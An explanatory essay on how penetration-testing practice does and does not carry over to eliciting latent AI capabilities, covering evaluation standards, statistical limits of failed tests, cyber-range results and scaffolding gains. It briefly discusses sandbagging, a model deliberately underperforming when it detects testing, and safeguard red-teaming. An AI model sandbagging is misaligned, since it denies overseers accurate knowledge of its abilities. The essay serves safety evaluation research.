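# Where the penetration testing analogy fails for eliciting latent AI capabilities

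## Penetration tests, capability elicitation and the argument that links them

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, within agreed limits, to find out whether and how real attackers could get in. Companies have bought such tests for decades, and the industry has written standards for running them. Capability elicitation, a younger practice, is the technical work (prompting, tools, supporting software, further training) that brings out the best performance an AI model can reach on a task. Evaluators use it to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company.

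When a penetration test or an attempt to elicit a capability fails, the goal may have been out of reach, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. Security testers have conventions for dealing with this uncertainty. They describe the attacker they are imitating, agree on how many weeks the test will last and write down what they tried. AI evaluators have fewer such conventions. Whether they should borrow those used in security testing depends on some premises that hold fairly well for a company network but may not hold for a model.

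### How a penetration test runs

Suppose a regional bank hires a security firm to attack its online banking service. They first agree on which web addresses, applications and offices the testers may attack, and which systems they must leave alone, such as servers that belong to an outside payment processor. Then they sign rules of engagement, which cover dates and hours, permitted techniques (perhaps fake emails to staff, but nothing that would knock the service offline), what happens to any customer data the testers find, and whom to call if something breaks. The document also protects the testers legally, since the same acts without permission are a crime.

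The next stage is reconnaissance, in which the testers collect what an outsider could learn, such as domain names, staff names and the software versions visible from the internet, and match it against known flaws. In exploitation they use one of those flaws to get in. The first foothold is rarely the goal, so from an ordinary employee's laptop they look for a way to gain an administrator's rights, then move from machine to machine towards whatever the bank most fears losing, repeating the reconnaissance on each one. If they are still outside with half the time gone, the bank may give them a leg-up, such as an employee's login, so that they can test the inner defences too.

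The testers' report lists each weakness, the steps that reproduce it, how serious it is and how to fix it. After the bank makes its repairs, the testers return for a retest and repeat the attacks that worked. If no attack worked, the bank takes some comfort from that, but how much depends on who the testers were and how long they had. A careful client therefore wants an attacker profile, which describes the adversary the test simulates, including its headcount, skill, time, money and access.

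Several published standards specify different parts of this work. SP 800-115, a 2008 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out four phases in order: planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with a loop from attack back to discovery. It also includes a template for rules of engagement. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, written by a group of practitioners, divides the work into seven stages, from the first conversation with the client to the final report. TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published in 2018, specifies which attackers the testers imitate. Specialists research which groups would plausibly attack a particular financial firm, and how. The testers then follow those scenarios against the firm's live systems, without its defenders knowing that a test is under way. The EU's later rules on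 threat-led penetration testing build on this framework.

Security practitioners usually call tests like those under TIBER-EU red-teaming. A red team imitates a particular adversary and tests how well the defenders notice and respond, while an ordinary penetration test looks for ways in, though the boundary is loose. AI developers then adopted the term and broadened it considerably.

### What capability elicitation involves

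A model's test score depends on both the model and the setup evaluators use to run it. The easiest part of the setup to change is the prompt. Evaluators can give clearer instructions, add a few worked examples or ask the model to plan before answering. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of steps without changing its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). A model without a scaffold can write a program in one reply, but with one it can also run the program, read the error message and try again.

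Another option is to use more test-time compute, the computation a model does while working on a task, for example on longer reasoning or repeated attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 2%, ten attempts give about an 18% chance of success, and 200 attempts give about 98%. Evaluators who stop at ten will most likely conclude that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who can make 200 attempts and tell a working answer from a broken one will almost certainly succeed.

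Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples or rewards, and it changes the model's weights. It is part of post-training, which covers all training after the first large training run, whether by the developer or by anyone else who can alter the weights. Refusals are a separate problem for evaluators. If a model declines to answer a question about nerve agents, the evaluators don't learn how much it could have explained. Developers therefore sometimes supply a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests.

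Elicitation targets latent capabilities, which are abilities that a model has, or could show with modest further work, but that ordinary use or testing does not reveal. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a model's measured performance below what others could obtain from it. It is hard for testers to detect because an under-elicited model and an incapable one can produce the same low score.

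A capability test therefore provides stronger evidence when the model succeeds than when it fails. A success shows that the model can do the task, however hard the evaluators tried, but a failure may only mean that they didn't try hard enough. Yet developers often need the model to fail, because they want to release it on the grounds that it lacks some dangerous ability. Evaluators can always try another prompt, so the work has no natural stopping point, and a company waiting to launch has reasons to stop early. Without some standard of adequate effort, two teams could test the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both call their work thorough.

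Such standards are at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on one common type of test, said that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI do commit to matching the elicitation that misusers could realistically achieve, but this leaves open what misusers could achieve.

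### Three tests that share a name

In AI, people use "red-teaming" for at least three different jobs. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, puts them under separate headings. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST that tested advanced AI, wrote it as a draft of voluntary guidelines, mainly for companies that develop large general-purpose models.

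Practice 3.1 of the draft deals with the theft of model weights. A thief who copies the weights has the model permanently and can run it without any filters that operate on the developer's side. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers consider penetration tests and cybersecurity red teams to learn how hard such a theft would be, including for insiders. Here the term "penetration test" is literal rather than an analogy, because the test targets the developer's own network.

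Practice 4.2 deals with people who already have an account and try to talk the model into something it should refuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls this unauthorised use, as opposed to the unauthorised access of a thief. The matching test is safeguard red-teaming, which tries to get past the model's refusals, filters and other protections rather than measure what the model can do. The institute's advice resembles penetration testing practice. It wants the red team to have a clearly defined goal and a measure of success, relevant expertise, independence from the developer, and at least as much information as an attacker would have. It also suggests waiving the terms of service and legal liability. Developers should compare the team's skill, resources and time with those of a real attacker, and where the team falls short, they can give it extra access or break a hard task into parts. The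 resemblance to a penetration test is close because, at least for a given request, an attacker either gets past a safeguard or does not. However, the institute warns that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards would hold up in real conditions.

Practice 4.1 covers measuring how well the model performs on tasks relevant to a feared misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends starting with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Evaluators should maximise the model's performance through prompts, scaffolding, fine-tuning or other means. If an attacker could use more effort or resources than the evaluators did, they should account for that gap when they interpret the result.

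The advice for capability evaluators is less detailed than the advice on safeguards. A red team that is weaker than the attacker is offered remedies, such as more access or an easier task. Capability evaluators are told only to allow for the gap, and Practice 4.1 contains no method for estimating its size. A security tester would probably use an attacker profile and a time budget, but the analogy is contested here. Evaluators have no barrier to get past, because they already have the model, often with more access than most attackers will get. They are trying to find out how capable it could be.

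The bank's testers can also carry out the real attack, or most of it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists the difficulty of imitating malicious actors among the main challenges in managing misuse, because organisations may lack the actors' time and niche expertise, and because a realistic imitation can be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. For example, nobody should make a volatile chemical weapon to see whether a model's instructions work. Capability evaluators therefore mostly use substitute tasks, and they then have to argue that success or failure on the substitute is evidence about the real task.

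Later guidance also separates the tests. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing from its best-practice guidance on evaluations and describes such testing as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities.

NIST announced this second draft of AI 800-1 in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March. Five days after the announcement, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the guidelines partly rested. NIST still listed the second draft as current on 2 March 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. The listing is weak evidence that anyone was still working on it, since the list also included the 2024 first draft, which the second had updated.

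The institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that it lacked a permanent leader and no longer published its research. On 24 November, though, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a new draft, SP 2400-801, for comment until 22 February. "SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI, and uplift is the help a person gets from a model beyond what other tools would give. The subject overlaps with Practice 4.1 of AI 800-1, so the new document may replace that part. The older draft's division of the tests does not depend on its official standing, and the guidelines would have been voluntary anyway.

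### The case for borrowing from security

Two papers from 2025 urge AI testers to learn from security practice. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported the preliminary agreements, scanning or vulnerability analysis that security testers treat as routine. The cyber papers covered the stages of a test better, but none described an attack on an AI component.

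Sinha and colleagues propose treating AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. They argue that AI teams lack formal procedures, proper imitation of adversaries, responsible disclosure of flaws and mature tools. The security field already has rules of engagement, structured threat modelling, a process for coordinated disclosure, and tool libraries, and extending these should be cheaper and faster than starting again. The deeper reason is that most AI products wrap a model in layers of ordinary software, and an attacker goes for the weakest layer, whether or not it counts as AI.

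The paper also sets out the opposing view, whose supporters hold that AI systems differ in kind from software, want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI flaws, and fear that following the security model would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, the vulnerabilities do not, because adversaries take the path of least resistance through either. This is fairly persuasive about vulnerabilities, but it does not address questions such as whether a model could design a pathogen, because that skill is not a weak layer that an intruder finds on the way in. The paper's proposal is about finding flaws, and it mentions capabilities only briefly. It advises teams to consult chemists or virologists when a test concerns AI-assisted weapon development, and it notes that models succeed as well as fail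 in ways people do not predict.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want AI teams to borrow more broadly from security. They describe red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, with roots in the war games of the Prussian army, and argue that AI developers have narrowed it to a search for flaws in individual models. They want AI teams to use security's decades of experience with testing and reporting, including shared frameworks of adversary behaviour and continuous monitoring. They also want organisations to track each issue, fix it and check that the fix has caused no new problem, which is close to the repair and retest at the end of a penetration test.

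Majumdar and colleagues envision red-teaming that begins when a system is first conceived and continues until it is retired. They name penetration testing as one of the narrow technical approaches that red-teaming should go beyond, so their work offers little support for using the penetration test itself as a template. Their working definition of AI red-teaming is structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, which is not really about measuring capabilities.

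Both papers support the general claim that security practitioners have spent decades learning to imitate adversaries in a documented, repeatable way, and that AI testers could avoid redoing some of that work. Neither paper argues for eliciting capabilities the way security firms test networks, so applying the claim to capabilities requires a further argument.

### The argument in four premises

When a client reads a failed penetration test as good news, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

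1. Testers at least as able as attackers of class A tried to reach the goal with effort E, and failed.
2. The attackers will meet the same target that the testers attacked.
3. Effort E comes near the best that attackers of class A could do.
4. The target did not change its showing because someone was testing it.

So the target is safe from attackers of class A, for now.

For the bank, class A might be a criminal gang of five people with three months to spend on an attack. The bank can hire equally skilled testers, pay for enough weeks of work and order a new test after any large change to its systems. The last premise needs some care even for a bank. Its servers will behave the same during a test, but its security staff might not if they know about it, so TIBER-EU keeps the test secret from them.

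Applied to a model, the first premise is that evaluators tried to elicit a dangerous level of performance and failed. Class A now consists of would-be misusers, who might be a lone biology graduate with a few thousand dollars or a state laboratory. Being "at least as able" covers both knowledge of the subject and skill at getting good work out of models, which do not always go together. Failure means that the model stayed below some threshold despite the evaluators' prompts, scaffolds, extra attempts and fine-tuning.

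The second premise becomes the claim that misusers will have the model in the same form as the evaluators did. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access, this depends on the tools and scaffolds that others can build around the model, and on any later training the developer does or allows. If the developer publishes the weights, it also depends on any training that others do. Sinha and colleagues point out that adversaries then have full access to the model's internals, and that the developer cannot mitigate a vulnerability after release. The bank's cycle of repair and retest has no obvious counterpart for such a model.

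For a model, E would presumably consist of the person-weeks of work on prompts and scaffolds, the number of attempts per task, the computation used for fine-tuning and the quality of the training examples. The third premise is that attackers of class A could not get much further by adding to any of these. To believe it, evaluators need at least a rough idea of the skill ceiling (the best performance attainable), both for people who do elicitation and for the model itself. Security certification uses a points score, called attack potential, for the effort an attack requires, and an evaluator who borrows the argument would want something similar.

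The fourth premise is that the model performed in the test as it would have performed elsewhere. This is false if the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the test, whether on its own initiative or because a developer trained it to. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, would make it easier for a model to sandbag on its own initiative. Researchers have produced sandbagging in experiments. Security has no standard way to handle a target that deliberately underperforms. Sinha and colleagues observe that with misaligned AI the software itself becomes the adversary, and the nearest parallel they find is the insider threat, an employee who works against the firm.

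Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion applies only to a given class of attacker at the time of the test, as in the bank's clean report. For a model, it would mean that people of class A, using the methods then available, could not get the dangerous performance out of it. A developer who wants to claim that the model lacks the ability altogether would need grounds beyond these premises.

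## What each test looks for: a way in, or a level of skill

A penetration test checks whether some sequence of actions, within the rules of engagement, takes an attacker from the starting point to the goal. One example is enough to show that such a path exists. If the bank's testers reach its payment system on the fourth day, the bank knows that an outsider can get there. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) describes the aim of this kind of work as proving that a vulnerability exists and showing what it exposes.

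Elicitation is meant to measure how well a model can do a task, so its result is a level of skill. A model that has once written a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, might succeed every time or once in a thousand tries. It might be able to do this for most kinds of software or only for the program in the test. Its best work might also be much better than what the evaluators saw.

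### One success in fifty

The model described earlier, which succeeds on 2% of independent runs, has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs and an 87% chance in a hundred. If one team does ten runs and another does a hundred, then about seven times in ten the first team will see no successes and the second will see at least one, so they will disagree about whether the model "can" do the task. Reporting success rates removes the disagreement, because a model with a 2% rate usually fails all of its first ten runs.

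The estimated rates are rough, though. After one success in ten runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.3% to 45%. After no successes in ten runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 26%. After a hundred failures in a row, that limit falls to 3%.

Attackers also get more than one try. Suppose evaluators want 95% confidence that an attacker with *k* tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate *p* must then satisfy (1 − *p*)^*k* ≥ 0.95, while *n* runs without a success rule out only values of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* < 0.05. Together these give *n* ≥ *k* × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58 failed runs for each of the attacker's tries. For an attacker with ten tries, that is about 585 runs. This calculation accounts only for chance variation between runs, because it assumes that the attacker uses the evaluators'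 own prompts and scaffold.

A security tester rarely needs to estimate a success rate, because a path through a bank's network generally stays open until someone closes it. The testers' report lists the steps, so the bank's own staff can follow them and get in too. One success is therefore enough to conclude that the bank is open to anyone who learns the steps. A model with a 2% success rate, by contrast, will still fail on about 49 of the 50 runs after a success, so an evaluator who sees one success can conclude only that the model's rate in that setup is above zero. A failed security test shows that the testers found no path in the time they had. If a model fails every run, the evaluator can conclude that its rate in that setup is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of runs.

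For some threats, one success is enough. An attacker can copy a working exploit and reuse it, so a model that produces an exploit in one run out of a hundred may be nearly as dangerous as a model that produces one every time. But someone who relies on a model's advice through months of laboratory work needs good answers most of the time and may not be able to tell which ones are bad, so evaluators of that threat have to measure reliability.

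Evaluators often report both kinds of result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to take over the whole network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the result is much stronger evidence that the model can take over the network than of how often it would.

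The security company Irregular tested a later OpenAI model and reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had an average success rate of 59% on one set of attack scenarios. On a separate set of short challenges, the model solved 20 of 22 at least once. The number of challenges solved at least once tends to rise with the number of attempts, even when the model stays the same.

AISI also uses a measure that can't be derived from a single success. It sets a required success rate, such as 80%, and a limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), then estimates the length of task that models can complete under those conditions, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

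### One experiment with two answers

A more recent AISI test shows how evaluators can answer both questions with the same runs. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Experts had reviewed its security design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way to break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

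If the experiment had been a penetration test of the network, it could have ended after the first success, because the model had found a way in. Part of the problem was a common kind of mistake. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that a misconfigured router let the model fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

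The other eleven runs were useful as a test of the model. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate on this network is at least about 78%. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also solved the network in every run it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A yes-or-no result would not have shown that difference. Engadget also reported AISI's warning that the results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their limits.

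Security testers sometimes measure levels too. NIST lists estimating how sophisticated an attacker would need to be as one use of a penetration test. A separate NIST catalogue of security controls, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, includes determining a system's "degree of penetration resistance" within limits of time, resources and skills. The contrast between the fields is therefore one of emphasis. Still, resistance is a different quantity from capability. It is the effort needed to break into a particular network, and a bank's estimate of it often rests on one team's experience of one test.

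### What a failed attack shows

Penetration tests cannot prove a negative, and neither can capability evaluations, which are often criticised for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, discuss penetration testing as one of several models for outside audits of AI companies. They point out that an easy break-in shows that the defences would probably not withstand real attackers of similar skill, but that a real state-level attacker might succeed where a realistic simulation of one had failed. Part of the reason, according to NIST, is that tests often have a narrow scope because time is short, while attackers can take as long as they like. Brundage and colleagues similarly say that the worst behaviour found in an AI evaluation gives only a lower bound on the worst harm possible.

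In security testing, for example, if AISI had used only GPT-5.6 Sol to attack the Zero Energy network, it would have found no way in, although stronger models could get in on every completed run.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, shows that longer tests would not solve the problem. A failure shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can ever show that it is secure, because security is a claim about an indefinite future. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and this could not show that nobody would ever guess it. The claim that someone will guess it can't be refuted either, unless it includes a deadline.

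Likewise, no number of failed attempts can disprove the claim that a model could do something dangerous if people only tried harder. A claim with limits, such as that five people with $50,000 will reach a given score within three months, can turn out to be wrong. This is a reason to state effort explicitly for both networks and models.

Negative results can also go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, another of AISI's simulated networks, which includes industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial control equipment. By May, AISI reported that a newer version had solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The newer version may have been more capable, so the April evaluators had not necessarily under-elicited the older one.

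The fields do differ in what other evidence can accompany a failed test. The bank can have someone read its firewall rules and configuration files, and NIST recommends combining such examination with testing. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a scheme is safe if certain assumptions hold. Developers of AI models have much less evidence of this kind. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Declare and Justify* that capabilities emerge from training and that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. Developers therefore usually have to rely more on a failed capability test.

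### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Two accounts of elicitation seem to contradict each other about how much a failed test shows. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether a model that failed would have succeeded with further training or a better scaffold. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of memory flaw, and a new scaffold raised this to 71%.

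In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on the performance a model might achieve in a given deployment. Evaluators use a "bounding adversary", such as a red team, that is at least as dangerous as the people they are worried about, and see how much it can achieve.

The accounts are more compatible than they seem, because they are mostly about different quantities. Let *s* be the best score the evaluators got, *a* the best score attackers of class A could get, and *c* the best score anyone could get by any method. A test establishes that *s* ≤ *c*, which is Barnett and Thiergart's lower bound. Clymer wants to show that *a* ≤ *s* + *m*, where *m* is a safety margin for imprecise elicitation. That can be true even if *c* is far above *s*, but it doesn't follow from the test alone.

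For a test to show what attackers could elicit from a model, the evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers. Clymer gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team would probably be both larger and more skilled than the terrorists. Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but doubt that they can match a state, whose abilities are hard to estimate because information about them is classified. Better access can make up for some lack of skill, for instance if evaluators can fine-tune the model and the public cannot. That advantage disappears if the weights leak or the developer publishes them.

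The choice of substitute tasks matters too. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on a substitute is reassuring only if nobody could do the real task without being able to do the substitute. If a model cannot design a pathogen from scratch but could help someone modify an existing one, a test of design would miss the danger. Evaluators must also have thought of the relevant threats. Clymer further assumes that the deployment stays fixed and that evaluators have ruled out deliberate underperformance.

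For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle much of what Clymer needs, though they think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short. The disagreement is sharper over a model that acts on its own. The relevant limit is then what the model can do by itself, which may be close to *c*, and Barnett and Thiergart find it unclear how anyone could justify claiming that evaluators had reached that limit. Redwood Research's analysis treats whether they have reached it as a messy empirical question that experiments can partly answer. It seems best to read Clymer's definition as a statement of elicitation's purpose. An evaluator who has not defended the extra assumptions has only the lower bound, just as a bank that knows nothing about its likely attackers learns only that one team failed to get in.

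### What happens after a finding

When testers find a hole, the bank closes it and has them check the repair. In Zero Energy, an administrator could correct the router's configuration, which would close that route to every attacker, however skilled.

A capability is much harder to remove. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in using protocol analysis, cryptography and knowledge of operating systems, much of which is probably also useful to programmers who pay for the model. A developer can more easily change who may use the model and which requests it will refuse. AISI disabled the safeguards against cyberattacks for its tests and says the results therefore do not reflect performance in public deployment. Stronger safeguards could reduce what the public gets from the model without changing its capabilities.

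Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and gave it to participants in Project Glasswing, an initiative that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts at more than $100 million. Participants were meant to use the model to secure critical software, so the patching that followed a finding about the model was for other people's programs. Likewise, after the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their own risk assessments.

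One objection is that developers can remove capabilities, either by unlearning (further training meant to erase particular knowledge) or by filtering dangerous material out of the data before training. Research suggests that unlearning is fragile, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that fine-tuning can rapidly undo it. Filtering lasts longer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models resisted such tampering more than ten times better than models protected by the best methods applied after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found filtering more robust than a leading unlearning method, and the advantage grew with model size.

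Even filtering does not remove a capability permanently. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The paper calls this not a very large amount, although collecting suitable training data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Glarou and Jaggi made relearning harder still by actively suppressing the unwanted knowledge throughout the first large training run. In their test on medical knowledge, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. These are useful gains, but both methods only make the capability harder to recover, and the experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones.

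Filtering and suppression also have to happen before or during that first training run. If a developer finds a dangerous capability in a finished model, they can use these methods only by training another model, which evaluators would then have to test from the beginning.

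## Whether the target is fixed: tools and scaffolding added after the test

If the bank's testers finish in March and a criminal gang attacks in September, the March report is useful only to the extent that the network has stayed the same. A target is fixed if nothing that affects the result changes between the test and the attack. No target is strictly fixed, so it helps to ask which parts change, who changes them and how much the changes affect the result.

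A model's weights can stay the same for months, but people usually use them as part of a system that also includes tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and a scaffold that ties these together. Users also learn which prompts and ways of dividing up a task work best, and they share much of this know-how online. The tools, scaffold and know-how can all improve after the evaluators have finished. A commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* points out that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist when its developer releases it.

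### How a scaffold raises performance with the same weights

A bare language model takes in one piece of text and puts out another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) explain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that this suits many tasks badly, because they have several parts, take a long time, need trial and error, or require the model to store information and find it again later. A scaffold provides the structure for such tasks.

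Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. If it writes out all ten at once, it succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Software added after the test could instead give the model one step at a time, check each result and, if the check fails, return the error message for another try. If each retry also works 80% of the time, allowing one retry per step raises the success rate to 96% for each step and about 66% for the whole task. Allowing two raises the whole-task rate to about 92%. The model still gets each step right only 80% of the time on a single try, but one failed try no longer ruins the whole task.

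The calculation assumes a reliable check and unrelated failures. A model that misunderstands step seven may get it wrong on every try. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin ran 30 coding agents from one model family on 55 tasks and found that the agents tended to fail on the same ones. For 23 of the tasks, more than half of the agents failed, and every round had at least one task that all of them failed. Real scaffolds therefore gain less from repetition than the calculation suggests.

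Scaffolding can also let an agent carry knowledge from one task to the next. Davidson and colleagues describe Voyager, a Minecraft agent that saved the code for each action it learned and built harder actions out of simpler ones. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports a more recent test on 97 tasks that required knowledge the model lacked. With frozen weights and no memory, the agent solved about 6% of the tasks on a single attempt, compared with about 17% when it had a store of instructions collected after earlier attempts. Storing experience without instructions added only about four percentage points to the 6%. An evaluator who tested the agent before it had collected any instructions could not have observed the 17% rate.

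Scaffolds seem unable to provide some capabilities. In the experiments in *SIA* (2026), further training led a model to write efficient code for a particular chip in ways that it had never produced under any scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where better tools let the hands do more but do not make them more dexterous. They assume that frozen weights eventually limit what scaffolding can achieve. But they hypothesize that improvement before that limit need not slow down steadily, because a new scaffold can open up solutions that the old one could not reach. They propose testing this by holding the model fixed and adding scaffold features one at a time, but they have not run the experiment.

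### Stationary and changing deployments

In Redwood Research's analysis of elicitation, Clymer calls a deployment stationary if the model and its environment are fixed. The earlier comparison between 100 contractors and lone-wolf terrorists applies to stationary deployments.

Most deployments change, though. Clymer notes that scaffolding and post-training methods might improve radically after release, and that a developer probably can't build a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The terrorists don't need to be good at research to benefit from it, because they can download what others have published. Clymer answers that the contractors can read the same publications, so they stay ahead of the terrorists as methods improve. This is right, but the contractors have to rerun the test with the new methods, because their old result doesn't cover them.

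The claim to defend is still *a* ≤ *s* + *m*, meaning that attackers can beat the evaluators' best score by no more than the safety margin. In a changing deployment, *a* depends on the date. For the claim to hold until the next test, *m* must cover everything attackers could gain from new tools, scaffolds and know-how in the meantime. A developer can forecast those gains, or monitor them and repeat the evaluation often enough that the deployment is roughly stationary between tests. Clymer suggests both. Monitoring is useful only if the developer can act on what it shows, so Clymer adds the condition that the AI software remains secure on the developer's own servers.

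Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which is similar to the margin *m*. A developer would introduce protective measures while a model's measured capabilities were still below the level considered dangerous, to leave room for later enhancements. The right size for the buffer depends on how much those enhancements add to the model's capabilities.

### Measurements of what scaffolds add

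Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to answer this in 2023. Enhancements improve different benchmarks by different amounts, so the team converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model was trained with an amount of computation *C*, and *C*′ is the estimated training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to match its enhanced performance, the gain is *C*′/*C*. For example, GPT-3.5 with an agent scaffold named LATS outperformed GPT-4 with basic prompting on a programming benchmark. The team estimated that GPT-4 had used ten times as much training computation, so the scaffold's gain was more than 10. However, the scaffold required about 80 times as much computation for each problem.

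Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and some were above 20. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites a similar range, five to twenty times, as a reason to take elicitation seriously. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Several of the enhancements also involved fine-tuning, so the range does not measure scaffolding alone. The gain also depends heavily on the task. Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain above 20 on some benchmarks but none in translation, even though it had a translation tool.

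The ratio has no meaning for some scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent that planned chemical syntheses and sent instructions to laboratory robots. No amount of training computation would let a bare language model do that, so there is no *C*′ to estimate. Scaffolds like this are a particular problem for evaluators because a test without them would miss the task altogether.

Forecasting, the first of Clymer's suggestions, would require knowing how fast such gains accumulate. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to find a trend in the 2023 figures and concluded that the data were insufficient. They also wanted experiments on how well different enhancements combine and on benchmarks closer to dangerous capabilities.

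AISI's more recent *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares scaffolds directly on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. It tracks the performance of the strongest model of the day in a minimal scaffold and in the best scaffold built outside AISI. The difference was largest in late 2024, when good scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, new models in the minimal scaffold did not even match the previous generation's best agent, so an evaluator who relied on that scaffold would have been more than a generation behind. The gap has since narrowed. AISI could not determine whether this is because scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark is nearly exhausted, or scaffold builders are slow to catch up with new models.

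Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models from three companies on the same tasks in three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold was a standard loop of reasoning and acting, one planned before acting, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs affected by a software defect, or by 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points.

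Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The results did not support this, since the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. Some of the difference may come from tools, because the standard loop had different web tools from the other two scaffolds. This is a flaw in a comparison of scaffold designs, but it matters less for whether a target is fixed, because people can add tools after a test as easily as scaffolds.

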